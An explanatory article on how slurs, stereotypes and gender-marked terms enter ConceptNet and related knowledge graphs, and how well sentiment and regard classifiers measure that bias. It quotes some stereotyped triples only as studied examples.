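# Offensive and gender-biased associations in ConceptNet and other common-sense knowledge graphs, and what filtering them does to the models built on them

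## What is a common-sense knowledge graph, and what makes an edge in it offensive or biased?

A common-sense knowledge graph is a database of everyday facts stored as a network. Its nodes are concepts, such as "dog" or "kitchen", and each edge links two nodes and has a label for how they relate, as in "a dog has a tail" or "an oven stands in a kitchen". People seldom write such facts down because everyone knows them, so AI researchers spent years collecting them for programs that had no other way to get them. The most widely used collection is ConceptNet, which grew out of a volunteer project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

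Volunteers, game players and dictionary editors supplied most of ConceptNet, and some of what they supplied consists of slurs or stereotypes, such as the idea that lawyers are dishonest. Two attempts to remove such material had different results. In version 5.8 (2020), ConceptNet's developers dropped entries that a dictionary marks as offensive, and reported no significant change on their benchmarks. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues removed every triple that their classifiers rated as positive or negative in tone, and the model they retrained was less biased but performed worse at its task. The two teams removed different things, so this section explains what the graph contains and what can be wrong with it.

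### Nodes, relations and weights

*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) describes each link, or edge, as a triple of start node, relation and end node. Harmless examples are (dog, HasA, tail), (net, UsedFor, catching fish) and (wheel, PartOf, car). The relation comes from a fixed list of 36. Some relations, such as PartOf, have a direction, while others, such as Synonym and RelatedTo, hold in both directions. RelatedTo is the vaguest, since it means only that two words have something to do with each other. Each edge also has a weight, a number that sets how much the edge counts in computations on the graph.

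A node is a word or phrase, usually with all its meanings combined. "Lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share a node, although ConceptNet can also hold a narrower node for the noun. The developers chose this design because it makes the graph easy to match to ordinary text, where words are also ambiguous. As a result, an edge that applies to only one sense of a word attaches to the whole word, and many ordinary words have a second, insulting sense.

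Some of the edges come from Open Mind Common Sense, an MIT project that gathered over a million English facts from more than 15,000 volunteers on the web between 1999 and 2016. Others come from Verbosity, an online word game whose players produce facts as they play; Wiktionary, a dictionary anyone can edit, with separate editions in many languages; and WordNet, a lexical database built by experts at Princeton University. The rest come from other word games, a Japanese dictionary, the category hierarchy of the older common-sense project Cyc, and the summary boxes on Wikipedia pages.

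ConceptNet 5.5 had over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes, about 1.5 million of them English. Wiktionary supplied 18.1 million of the edges, roughly 85%. Speer and colleagues say that much of the graph's character still comes from Open Mind Common Sense and the games, because they supply the more specific relations, such as PartOf and UsedFor.

Few researchers use all of ConceptNet. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, keep 3.3 million English edges of version 5.7, and Pirrò (2026), in *The Graph Language*, works with a preprocessed copy of about 2.4 million triples and 17 relations. Any estimate of how much of ConceptNet is biased therefore depends a good deal on which subset someone measured. It also depends on the version, because versions before 5.8 lack the 2020 filter. ConceptNet's blog lists no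 data release after 5.8, so the graph has more or less stopped changing.

### What other systems take from the graph

Other software most often uses the graph through word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with related meanings get similar lists. Programs usually learn these numbers from text, by looking at which words turn up in similar sentences. When ConceptNet's developers announced version 5.5 in 2016, they illustrated a known weakness of learning from text alone with the baseball rivals "Red Sox" and "Yankees", which such a method treats as meaning nearly the same thing because people write similar sentences about both.

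The developers use the graph's stated relations to adjust embeddings learned from text. Words joined by an edge move closer together, while each word also stays near its original position. The resulting embeddings are called Numberbatch. Some words in the graph have no text-based embedding, so their positions come entirely from their neighbours. If those neighbours are insults, the word is placed near them, with no original position to offset their influence.

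A classifier can also look up edges directly. *Towards One-Shot Learning for Text Classification using Inductive Logic Programming* (Afroozi Milani, Cyrus and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023) describes a program that sorts short to-do items into categories such as "family" and "work" after seeing one or a few examples. Given "call mother", the program fetches the words that ConceptNet links to "call" and "mother", finds that "mother" has a RelatedTo edge to "family", and derives the general rule that an item belongs to a category if it contains a word related to the category's name. With more examples, it learned to follow two edges in a row, from "mother" through "family" to "home". From one positive and one negative example, it reached about 70% accuracy, against 47% for a small neural network.

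In the same experiments, a different learning method, given two examples per category, produced the rule that an item belongs to "family" if it contains a word related to "shop". The program uses the graph's edges without checking whether they are sensible or fair. A person can at least read the rule and object to it, which is harder with embeddings.

Entity typing means assigning a named thing in a sentence to categories such as person, politician or city. Here the category names are words with nodes in ConceptNet, so a model can use the edges between them as hints about which categories belong together (a politician is a person, for instance). These hints are most useful for categories with few or no training examples, where there is also the least data to counteract a bad edge.

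Text generators can take in even more of the graph because researchers can train them directly on its triples. Mehrabi and colleagues studied two such models, one that writes new triples and one that writes short stories.

### Who still uses ConceptNet?

In 2020 the technology news site Gilbane reported that more than 700 AI papers had cited ConceptNet and that its online service received over 500,000 queries a day. Language models have since become much better at common-sense tests. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a 2026 paper on language models and meaning, reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and 87.5% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so they may not need a database to supply facts such as that ovens are found in kitchens.

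Researchers still publish work that uses ConceptNet, for example to supplement a language model. Pirrò trained a component that turns a relevant piece of the graph into input for a language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, whose parameters stay fixed. Averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks, the model alone scored 65.9%, the same model fully retrained on the tasks without the graph scored 78.2%, and Pirrò's method scored 85.3%. Most of the gain over retraining came from a single benchmark about physical common sense, where accuracy rose from 65.6% to 89.7%. On the other three, the gain was between about 0.3 and 3.7 points. Pasting triples into the prompt as text gave averages of 54% to 55%, worse than the model alone. FLAN-T5-XXL dates from 2022, so these figures are weak evidence about what the graph would add to a leading model today.

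A common-sense knowledge graph can also make a decision easy to audit. Boufouss and colleagues work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They convert both sentences into ConceptNet-style triples, add some edges from ConceptNet, and give a classifier only the triples. In their example, one sentence has two girls playing soccer in a park and the other has children outdoors. The edges (girl, IsA, child) and (park, AtLocation, outdoors) connect the two sentences, and an auditor can read them. On SNLI, a standard set of such sentence pairs, the method came within 1.9 points of a model given the text.

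They then removed the ConceptNet edges, and accuracy did not fall (0.892 with them, 0.895 without). They did not repeat this test on ANLI, a harder dataset where outside knowledge might matter more. On the evidence so far, their system benefits more from ConceptNet's vocabulary of relations than from its facts. They used ConceptNet 5.7, the last version before the offensive-term filter, and they list the cultural bias of ConceptNet's coverage among their limitations.

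Robotics is a newer application of ConceptNet. *ConceptBot* (2025) adds ConceptNet to a language model that plans a robot's tasks, to give the model more information about the objects around the robot.

Researchers also use ConceptNet to test language models. In *Navigating Semantic Relations*, Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025) drew 100 random edges for each relation and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to name the relation between the two words. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with ConceptNet was 0.385 when it chose among five relations and only 0.094 when it chose among all of them. The researchers interpret this as a gap in the model's common sense, but some of the disagreement may arise because more than one relation can often fit a pair of words. They kept only English edges and removed self-links and duplicate pairs, but they describe no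 check for offensive content. A model could therefore be marked wrong for not reproducing a stereotype in ConceptNet.

The graph is now mostly used as an add-on, a notation or a test. As an add-on, it usually supplements a language model that has stereotypes of its own, which cleaning the graph would not remove. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) writes 1,018 stereotypes as triples, including one that links young people to a lack of work ethic, to look for them inside such models.

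What the graph adds could still matter. *Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that a gendered concept shifts a language model's responses toward the stereotype even when the concept is only part of the scene and doesn't describe anyone. A stereotyped edge in a prompt might have a similar effect, but this is only a plausible worry for now because the experiment used short constructed prompts, not edges from a graph.

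### Four problems that often run together

The harm done by an offensive or biased edge is usually called representational harm, meaning harm that comes from how a group is portrayed rather than from what its members are denied. If a graph links a group's name to crime, it portrays the group badly wherever someone uses it, even before anyone in the group is denied something such as a bank loan. Mehrabi and colleagues take their definition from earlier work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others, in which such harm occurs "when systems reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". It includes stereotyping, denigration and under-representation.

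They then apply the idea to a set of statements, counting flattering generalisations as well as hostile ones. They class "British people are brilliant" as favouritism and "lawyers are dishonest" as prejudice. The flattering statement probably does the British little harm, but a filter that follows this definition removes praise along with abuse.

At least four different things can be wrong with the graph under this heading, and they call for different remedies.

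An **offensive term** is a word that is itself a slur or insult, whatever it is linked to. In ConceptNet, such a term typically appears in an edge between the ordinary name of a group and a slur for that group. ConceptNet's developers explain in the 2020 post *ConceptNet 5.8* that these edges come from dictionary definitions. A dictionary can label a word offensive, but the edge can't record that label and works in both directions, so a person who looked up the ordinary word could get a list of hateful synonyms. A list of bad words can identify many of these edges, as can the labels that dictionaries put on offensive senses.

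Neither of those would catch (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest), which Mehrabi and colleagues found in ConceptNet. This edge is a **stereotyped association**. Each word is inoffensive on its own, so no dictionary has reason to label either, and it would make no sense to delete "lawyer" or "dishonest" from the graph. Only the combination is offensive, so a person or a classifier has to judge the whole edge, which is much harder than checking a word against a list. Some negative edges are true (a swindler is dishonest), and a filter based only on tone will remove those too.

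An edge can be biased without being insulting if it uses a gender-marked word for a role. For example, an edge might join "politician" to "statesman", which is if anything a compliment. But "statesman" is a word for men, and women also hold the role, so a model that relies on the edge may treat the role as male. A filter based on a slur list would keep this edge. A tone filter would either keep it or remove it because it is flattering, not because it is gendered. Swapping in a neutral word might work, but does nothing about slurs. The habit of using gender-marked words is also easy to overlook; "policeman" is among the words for which Mehrabi and colleagues collected associations.

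Finally, some **groups have few edges**. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that "Persian" might have far fewer statements than "British". When they counted statements for their target words, the counts ranged from zero to thousands. Deleting edges can't fix this shortage and can make it worse. If a group has only ten edges, a single hostile one is a tenth of what the graph holds about that group, and a filter that removes it along with three harmless ones leaves six. Collecting more edges would help with the shortage, but if they come from the same kinds of volunteers and games as before, some will be stereotypes.

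## How do slurs and stereotypes get into ConceptNet?

Slurs and stereotypes enter ConceptNet by several routes because its sources collected different things for different purposes. Volunteers typed in what they believed about the world, and players of a word game typed in clues. Wiktionary's editors defined slurs accurately and marked them with warnings, but ConceptNet dropped the warnings when it imported the definitions. WordNet's experts wrote entries that treat men as the default.

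### What volunteers typed in

*Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) quotes the home page of Open Mind Common Sense, which asked the public for things that people "understand so well we take them for granted". Someone who sincerely believed a stereotype could submit it in answer to that request, just as they could submit the fact that dew is wet.

Contributors could choose from about 25 activities, according to *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002). Some gave them a sentence with a blank, such as "A hammer is for" or "People want". Others let them write freely in plain English, because the project's founders worried that templates alone would capture only a small part of what people know. One activity showed a two-line story in which Bob has a cold and goes to the doctor, and asked for related knowledge. One sample reply was "The doctor wore a stethoscope around his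 neck". The story does not say whether the doctor is a man, so the contributor added that detail, probably without noticing.

By then about 8,000 people had entered some 400,000 statements. Singh sorted them by sentence pattern and put 4.8%, or roughly 19,000, under "properties of people". That category would cover harmless observations as well as prejudices.

A program generated ConceptNet's graph automatically from 700,000 sentences by more than 14,000 authors (Liu and Singh, 2004, *ConceptNet*). In the 2007 version, the program compared each sentence with a list of patterns (Havasi, Speer and Alonso, *ConceptNet 3*). A sentence of the form "[noun phrase] is [adjective phrase]", for example, became an edge that gives the noun a property. The program then removed punctuation and very common words from each phrase and reduced the remaining words to their stems.

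These steps can make a claim stronger than its author intended. Suppose a volunteer writes "Some lawyers are dishonest", which would be just as true of any other profession. Programs that perform such steps usually discard common words like "some", so the resulting edge is about lawyers in general.

ConceptNet 3 had checks on its entries, but they were better suited to catching pranks than prejudices. Every edge started with a score of 1, for the person who entered it. The score rose by a point whenever someone else independently entered the same thing, and visitors to a newer version of the website could also vote it up or down by a point. An edge with a score of zero or below counted as unreliable, and the site stopped using it to draw analogies. Havasi and colleagues give "A garage is for asdfghjkl" as an example of such an edge.

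A statement's score measures how many people agree with it, and many people agree on stereotypes. A single downvote is enough to cancel a prank that only one person entered, but if ten people independently enter the same stereotype, its score is 10 and it takes ten objectors to bring it down to zero.

The website could also have spread a stereotype from one group to another. If two concepts had many similar edges, the site asked visitors whether a fact about one was also true of the other. Two nationalities would probably have had many similar edges, so an insult about one could have prompted a question about the other. Havasi and colleagues report no such case, but their description of the method doesn't rule it out.

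They also summarise a 2002 evaluation in which human judges rated a random sample of the volunteers' statements. The judges considered three quarters "largely true", more than four fifths "largely objective and sensible", and 84% common enough for someone to know by high school. *Volunteers Created the Web* adds that in an evaluation from the same year, judges classed about 47% of the statements as general facts and 16% as specific facts, which leaves more than a third as neither.

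If the sample was representative, around 100,000 of the 400,000 statements collected by then were not largely true. The ratings provide little information about bias, though, because raters were not asked whether a statement demeans anyone, and they could easily have judged a familiar stereotype to be something that people know by high school.

### Clues from a word game

Verbosity has a different weakness, because its facts about a word are clues from a guessing game. One player gives clues to a secret word by filling in sentence templates, and the other tries to guess the word as quickly as possible.

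A clue can work without being true. For the secret word "lawyer", the clue "dishonest" may bring a quick guess if both players know the stereotype, even if neither believes it. A correct guess shows that the players share an association, which is weaker evidence that the clue is true than a volunteer's sincere statement. A rhyme or a private joke can also win a round, but the resulting edge would be useless rather than offensive.

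ConceptNet's developers knew about these problems before 2020. Earlier versions used rules of thumb to filter out bad answers from Verbosity and material from "a few particularly unhelpful contributors and topic areas" in Open Mind Common Sense. The developers don't report how much these rules removed, or how much of that was offensive rather than nonsensical.

Some malformed phrases became concepts anyway. A message about Bug 445125 on the project's mailing list includes a sample. One is half a sentence about something charming but expensive to heat, and another contains the quoted claim that a criminal is likely to have a weapon. According to the message, not all of them came from Verbosity. Most of these phrases are harmless, but they suggest that nobody read each entry before it became a concept.

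### How a dictionary's warning disappears

The slurs that prompted the 2020 filter came mainly from Wiktionary, and they could enter ConceptNet without anyone being prejudiced or careless with the facts.

1. Wiktionary's editors write an entry for X. They label it "offensive", define it as "an immigrant", and perhaps add a note on where the word came from and why people should not use it.
2. ConceptNet's import program reads the entry and makes an edge between the word and its definition, such as (X, Synonym, immigrant).
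3. The edge has no place for the label or the note, so the program leaves them out.
4. Because Synonym works in both directions, software can also read the edge as (immigrant, Synonym, X).
5. Someone looks up "immigrant" and gets X as a synonym, with no warning.

The reversal in the fourth step probably does as much damage as the missing label. Dictionary readers mostly find X by looking up X, so they have usually met the word already and want to know what it means. In ConceptNet, a person or program can find it by looking up "immigrant". If a group has twenty slurs, Wiktionary can have a separate entry and warning for each, but ConceptNet links all twenty to the same ordinary word.

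The slurs can also come from languages other than English. ConceptNet imports several editions of Wiktionary, and each edition defines words from hundreds of languages, so a French or German insult can end up linked to the ordinary English name of the group it targets.

A harmless word for a food can also be slang for an ethnic group. Wiktionary can label the slang sense alone, but ConceptNet's import can still link the food's node to the group.

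ConceptNet's developers describe the original definitions as "appropriate to find in a dictionary, but not elsewhere". They explain how the slurs got in but do not say how many there were.

### Men as the default in WordNet

WordNet's experts sort words into sets of synonyms, write a definition for each set, and arrange the sets in a hierarchy from general to specific. McCrae, Zhu and colleagues reviewed the database for the 2024 edition of Open English Wordnet, an open-source continuation of Princeton's WordNet, and found gender bias in several places (*Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet*).

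Some of the bias comes from which words were included and how they were grouped. "Policeman" was in the same set as "police officer", with a definition that applies to any member of a police force. "Policewoman" was below that set in the hierarchy, as a kind of police officer or policeman. There was an entry for "slovenly woman" but none for a slovenly man, although there was one for "rich man".

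Some definitions also use male pronouns for people of any gender. The entry for "researcher" described a scientist who devotes "himself" to research. McCrae and colleagues counted 1,069 male pronouns in the definitions of the 2023 edition, and found that 181 of them referred to a noun that could mean anyone. Only two of the 164 female pronouns did so, one for a shopper and one for a teacher.

Definitions of women's roles in Princeton WordNet were also shorter, averaging 8.1 words against 9.6 for men's. Part of that gap is harmless, since "a female actor" is a good definition of "actress". It is harder to defend defining "horseman" as "a man skilled in equitation" but "horsewoman" as "a woman horseman".

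Finally, the database has far more famous men than women. The 2024 edition still lists 6,778 names of men and 845 of women. McCrae and colleagues consider this hard to fix, because women were historically kept out of many of the roles that make people famous.

These biases probably do not reach ConceptNet equally. A graph of short edges can easily take over WordNet's groupings, which would give (police officer, Synonym, policeman) and the rather absurd (policewoman, IsA, policeman). A "himself" in a definition is less likely to affect an edge. A later edition of Open English Wordnet changed many of these entries, but ConceptNet's last data release came four years before it and so cannot include the changes.

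### How often do other datasets warn their users?

A warning about a word can be lost only if the source included one. *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used in Linked Open Data* (Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen, 2023) measured how often four widely used datasets mark such terms. The datasets were Wikidata, the volunteer-edited database connected to Wikipedia; the Getty Art & Architecture Thesaurus, a vocabulary for museums and archives; Princeton WordNet; and Open Dutch WordNet. The study did not examine ConceptNet, but both wordnets belong to the family of resources that ConceptNet imports.

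The 75 English and 82 Dutch terms come from a guide by museum professionals, who recommend avoiding, explaining or replacing them. The list covers much more than slurs. It contains racial insults, but also "ethnic group", for which the professionals advise only caution.

A plain search gave more than 203,000 English and 47,000 Dutch hits. Many were unrelated to the guide's concerns, such as "primitive data type", a programming term. One outdated word for Black people accounted for thousands of hits in the titles of archival records, mostly about American Civil War soldiers whose regiments had the word in their official names. These totals are therefore a poor measure of how much offensive content there is.

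To remove irrelevant hits, the researchers compared the words around each hit with a description of the contentious meaning and kept at most the ten closest matches per term in each dataset and language. This left 2,307 entries. Two of the researchers checked 240 of them by hand and judged 72% relevant, which would mean more than 1,600 relevant entries overall. The full number could be much higher, because they kept only the closest matches.

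They then checked whether entries with a contentious term as a main name or headword marked the term as contentious, either with a word such as "derogatory" in the description or with a tag that software can read.

| Dataset | Entries with a contentious name or headword | Marked | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 657 | 21 | 3% |
| Getty thesaurus | 91 | 14 | 15% |
| Princeton WordNet | 117 | 11 | 9% |
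| Open Dutch WordNet | 79 | 10 | 13% |

About 28% of the hand-checked sample used the term in a harmless sense, so some of the unmarked entries need no marker. Even if we remove 28% of the entries from each of the four rows, and assume that all of those were unmarked, less than a quarter of the remaining entries in any row would be marked.

The markers are also inconsistent. Princeton WordNet labels one racial term "archaic and pejorative today" in one entry but lists it as an ordinary synonym in another. Its machine-readable tag for disparaging words uses a type of link that also marks plurals and comparatives, so a program can't treat every such link as a warning.

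Nesterov and colleagues also found a case outside ConceptNet that closely resembles the Wiktionary problem. Open Dutch WordNet labels a homophobic slur "pejorative" and "offensive" in one place but not in another. The unlabelled entry feeds an online dictionary, which shows three offensive Dutch words as regular synonyms of "homosexuality".

### Is crowdsourcing to blame?

ConceptNet's developers introduced the 2020 filter in response to "crowdsourced data that shouldn't appear in ConceptNet". This explanation is fair for Open Mind Common Sense and Verbosity, where untrained people entered false, hostile or silly statements. Stricter screening of contributors and their answers would have kept some of those statements out.

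That explanation fits Wiktionary much less well. Volunteers write Wiktionary, but its definitions of the slurs were accurate and often carried the right label. A professional dictionary would also define these words, and the same import program would strip its warnings just as thoroughly. Princeton WordNet, for example, begins its definition of one slur for Asian labourers with "ethnic slur" in brackets. An import that keeps only the word and its place in the hierarchy would produce (X, IsA, labourer) without the warning.

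Volunteer editing may be partly to blame here too. Wiktionary's labels are inconsistent, so ConceptNet's developers had to exclude some edges by hand. More editorial control might help with that. In the figures from Nesterov and colleagues, volunteer-edited Wikidata has the lowest share of marked entries. But most entries in each of the three other datasets are unmarked too, including those in the Getty thesaurus, which has guidelines for its editors to avoid language that groups of people may find offensive.

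At least two things went wrong. First, some sources contained bad statements, including the expert-made one, with its policemen and its "woman horseman". Second, the import took accurate definitions of offensive words and left out the information that made them accurate. Vetting the contributors would not have prevented the second problem, because they had written the definitions properly.

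## How much of ConceptNet is biased, and how well can that be measured?

Mehrabi and colleagues made the main attempt to measure bias in ConceptNet, testing over 100,000 triples that mention a social group. Their two classifiers rated 4.5% and 3.4% of these triples as positive or negative in tone. Both figures are rough, because the classifiers' ratings often differ from people's and tone is a poor guide to bias. Tone works especially badly for gender, since many stereotypes about women and men sound neutral or even complimentary.

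### Which triples they tested

Mehrabi and colleagues took 321 words from StereoSet, a dataset for testing language models for stereotypes, and added eight that it lacked, such as "Armenian", to make 329. About 160 of the words are places or nationalities, 120 are professions, 40 are gender words such as "she", "lady" and "stepfather", and only about a dozen concern religion. A few, such as "church" and "Quran", do not refer to people. The list has no category for disability or sexual orientation, and the researchers acknowledge that it leaves out non-binary people.

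They collected every triple in ConceptNet 5.7 that contains one of these words and turned each into a sentence. For example, (American, IsA, citizen of America) became "American is a citizen of America". Then they masked the group's name, because a classifier can react to the name itself. *Improving Commonsense Bias Classification by Mitigating the Influence of Demographic Terms* (Lee and Kim, 2024) describes a later experiment without masking, in which the classifier rated "Sweden causes war" as negative but "Iraq causes war" as neutral, while human raters considered both negative.

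Two classifiers rated each masked sentence as positive, negative or neutral. The first was VADER, a program that measures sentiment, or emotional tone. It looks up each word in a list of emotionally charged words, adjusts for context, and gives the sentence a score from -1 to 1. Mehrabi and colleagues counted scores of 0.05 or more as positive and scores of -0.05 or less as negative.

The second classifier measures regard, which is whether a sentence makes the group look good or bad. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced this measure in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* after two popular sentiment tools gave a neutral rating to a sentence about someone who had worked as a pimp for 15 years. A sentence can also have negative sentiment but reflect well on the person, such as one reporting that someone known for kindness died alone.

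### The two scores

The overgeneralisation score is the percentage of a group's triples that a classifier rates as negative, or as positive:

negative score = 100 × (negative triples about the group) ÷ (all triples about the group)

positive score = 100 × (positive triples about the group) ÷ (all triples about the group)

If a classifier rates 10 of a group's 200 triples as negative and 4 as positive, the group's negative score is 5% and its positive score is 2%. The two scores are calculated separately, so a group can score high on both, as "psychologist" does in ConceptNet.

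The disparity score measures how much the groups differ from each other. It is the variance of their overgeneralisation scores:

disparity = average over all groups of (the group's score − the mean score)²

Suppose there is only one other group, with a negative score of 1%. The mean is 3%, each group is 2 points away from it, and the disparity is (2² + 2²) ÷ 2 = 4. The square root of this variance, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret: a typical group is 2 percentage points from the mean. If every group had a negative score of 50%, the disparity would be zero, so a low disparity doesn't mean that a graph is free of insults.

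Mehrabi and colleagues apply the same formula to the number of triples per group to see whether some groups have far more coverage than others.

### What they found

Mehrabi and colleagues ran the same test on GenericsKB, a collection of general statements such as "Trees produce oxygen". Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (*GenericsKB*, 2020) extracted most of the collection from web text. Mehrabi and colleagues used a higher-quality subset and tested the sentences whose main topic is one of the target words. In the table, a "loaded" statement is one that the classifier rated as positive or negative, and the standard deviations come from the published variances.

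| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Statements tested | over 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Loaded, by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Loaded, by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Highest positive sentiment score of any group | about 30% | about 80% |
| Highest negative regard score of any group | about 17% | 100% |
| Standard deviation of negative sentiment scores | 2.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Standard deviation of negative regard scores | 3.0 points | 15.4 points |

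Some of the gap between the two resources may be due to their format, so the gap doesn't show that GenericsKB is ten times as biased. A ConceptNet triple is often just a pair of words, such as two synonyms, while a GenericsKB entry is a full sentence, with more words that can affect a classifier's result.

The extreme scores also need some caution because some target words have very few statements, and a group with a single statement can only score 0% or 100%. In ConceptNet, the number of triples per word has a standard deviation of about 376, more than the average of roughly 310.

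The 4.5% is a share of only the triples about these 329 words. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues put ConceptNet at 34 million triples in all languages, so Mehrabi and colleagues tested about 0.3% of it. Most of the rest is probably not about social groups, but it must include some stereotypes about groups not on the list.

Within the tested triples, professions had the largest loaded share. These figures are averages over the words in each category:

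| Category | Loaded, by sentiment | Loaded, by regard |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Religion | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Gender | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Profession | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| All words | 5.1% | 4.0% |

The average over all words in the regard column does not quite match the category figures. Given the number of words in each category, it should be about 7%, so either one of the figures is a misprint or the researchers calculated the average differently. The sentiment column is consistent.

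Some of the loaded triples are plainly prejudiced. In one, a church is used for brainwashing, and in another, a grandmother is capable of forwarding "numerous annoying prayer emails". "CEO" had mostly positive associations, "politician" mostly negative ones, and "Muslim" had a much higher negative score than most other words.

### How often are the classifiers right?

To check the classifiers, Mehrabi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 1,000 ConceptNet statements as favourable, prejudiced or neutral towards the group. Three workers rated each statement. The sentiment classifier agreed with the workers' labels 83.1% of the time, and the regard classifier 75.4% of the time. The researchers call this reasonable agreement and keep using both measures, but acknowledge that the labels are noisy.

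These percentages overstate how well the classifiers work, because most of the statements were neutral. The published accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that roughly four fifths of the workers' labels were "neutral". A program that always answered "neutral" would therefore have agreed with the workers about 80% of the time, nearly as often as the sentiment classifier and probably more often than the regard classifier.

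Precision and recall are more informative because they measure how well the classifiers find prejudice. Precision is the share of flagged statements that the workers judged prejudiced, and recall is the share of all prejudiced statements that the classifier flags. On ConceptNet, regard had a precision of 0.342 and a recall of 0.698. This means that about 34 of every 100 triples it flagged were prejudiced. Those 34 are 69.8% of about 49 prejudiced triples, so it missed about 15.

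The table shows the same calculation for sentiment and for a simple list of biased keywords, which Mehrabi and colleagues used as a baseline.

| Method | Flagged as prejudiced | Correct | Wrong | Prejudiced triples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regard | 100 | 34 | 66 | 15 |
| Sentiment | 100 | 53 | 47 | 148 |
| Keyword list | 100 | 47 | 53 | about 400 |

The regard measure flags most of the prejudiced triples, but also many that aren't prejudiced. About half of the triples that the sentiment measure flags are prejudiced, but it misses almost three quarters of all prejudiced triples. Both measures do better than the keyword list, which is some reason to use them.

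Recall is probably worse in the full graph than in this sample. The researchers made sure that the sample had plenty of favourable, prejudiced and neutral statements, presumably by using the classifiers' own ratings. If so, the sample has too few triples that the classifiers rated as neutral, which is where the missed prejudice is. The classifiers rated about 96% of all the tested triples as neutral, so even a small error rate among those would mean many missed prejudiced triples.

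Regard flagged about 3,600 triples as loaded. Its precision was 0.342 for prejudice and 0.383 for favouritism, so the workers would probably have agreed with only about 1,200 to 1,400 of those labels. Regard also missed an unknown number of loaded triples, so the true share could be lower or higher than the headline figure of 3.4%, and the published data aren't enough to tell which.

The workers did not agree very well with each other either. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.38 on ConceptNet and 0.50 on GenericsKB. Kappa is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If four fifths of the ConceptNet labels are neutral, two raters would agree about two thirds of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.38 means they agreed roughly 80% of the time. ConceptNet's triples may be harder to rate because they are so short. For instance, it isn't obvious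 whether "politician is capable of tell lies" is a slur on politicians or a remark about what politicians sometimes do.

### A classifier built for other sentences

Some of regard's errors are easy to understand given how Sheng and colleagues trained the classifier. They had only 302 labelled sentences, of which they used 212 for training, 60 for development and 30 for testing. Accuracy on the test sentences was just under 80%. A language model had written the sentences by continuing openings such as "The woman worked as", and the groups they described were women and men, Black and White people, and gay and straight people.

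Three of the four categories that Mehrabi and colleagues tested (origin, religion and profession) are therefore mostly or entirely missing from the classifier's training data. By contrast, *BOLD* (2021), a dataset for measuring bias in generated text, applies the regard classifier only to gender and race because it was trained on so few groups. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) has the same restriction.

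Masking partly answers this objection, because hiding the word "Muslim" from the classifier makes it matter less that it was never trained on sentences about Muslims. But the rest of the sentence can still differ from its training data. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, consider the original classifier hard to apply to realistic text because it was trained only on templates, and they trained a replacement on sentences from the web. Sentences made from ConceptNet triples resemble templates in being short and repetitive, but "[group] is related to dishonest" is still not much like a training sentence such as "The woman worked as a nurse".

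### When tone and bias come apart

Even a perfect sentiment classifier would sometimes misjudge bias. Mehrabi and colleagues present "British" as an example of extreme overgeneralisation, with high scores for both positive and negative sentiment. Their word cloud of phrases from its negative triples includes "accident and emergency", "actual bodily harm", "antisocial behaviour order", "backpedalling" and "bedevilled".

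These are British terms and spellings. Wiktionary almost certainly labels them as British English, and ConceptNet's import must have turned the label into a link to the word "British". A triple that links "bedevilled" to "British" describes the word's spelling, not British people, so at least part of the apparent prejudice against the British is an artefact. Other nationalities that share a name with a language or regional variety may have the same problem.

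Udagawa and colleagues use a second classifier that might prevent this. Before they measure regard, it checks whether a word refers to people, so that "Asian visitors" counts and "Asian cuisine" does not. They developed it for web text and did not apply it to ConceptNet, but a similar check would probably remove many of the "British" triples.

Other triples are about people and are true but unpleasant. The word cloud for "female" contains insults, but it also contains "cervical cancer", a medical association that a common-sense graph should probably keep. The list of professions includes "prisoner", which *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of bias in knowledge graphs, mentions as one of the more disfavoured words. One would expect a prisoner's associations to be negative.

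Measuring bias by its tone also misses a lot of it. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of gender stereotypes in language models, uses 16 stereotypes from an earlier dataset, including that women are empathetic and caring, neat and diligent, social, and beautiful, and that men are self-confident, professional, rational, and leaders. Most of the 16 sound like compliments. A classifier would rate "women are caring" as either neutral or favouritism towards women, but the belief can lead people to expect women to do the caring. Kraft and Usbeck similarly argue that a measure of gender bias should distinguish hostile sexism from benevolent sexism.

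A tone classifier also cannot detect gender-marked words such as "statesman". Masking can even hide this kind of bias. The target professions include "policeman" and "handyman", so the researchers replaced these words before classification, which removed the "-man" that marks the job as male.

Sheng and colleagues found that sentiment is a weaker substitute for regard in sentences about work. People's sentiment and regard ratings had a correlation of 0.95 for sentences about how others view someone, but 0.70 for sentences about someone's occupation. For the occupation sentences, VADER's sentiment scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with people's regard ratings. Sentences about jobs tend to use neutral words, even when people look down on the job. Much gender stereotyping is about who does which job, so a low score for gender is weak evidence that the graph treats women and men alike.

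### The claim about "38.6% of facts"

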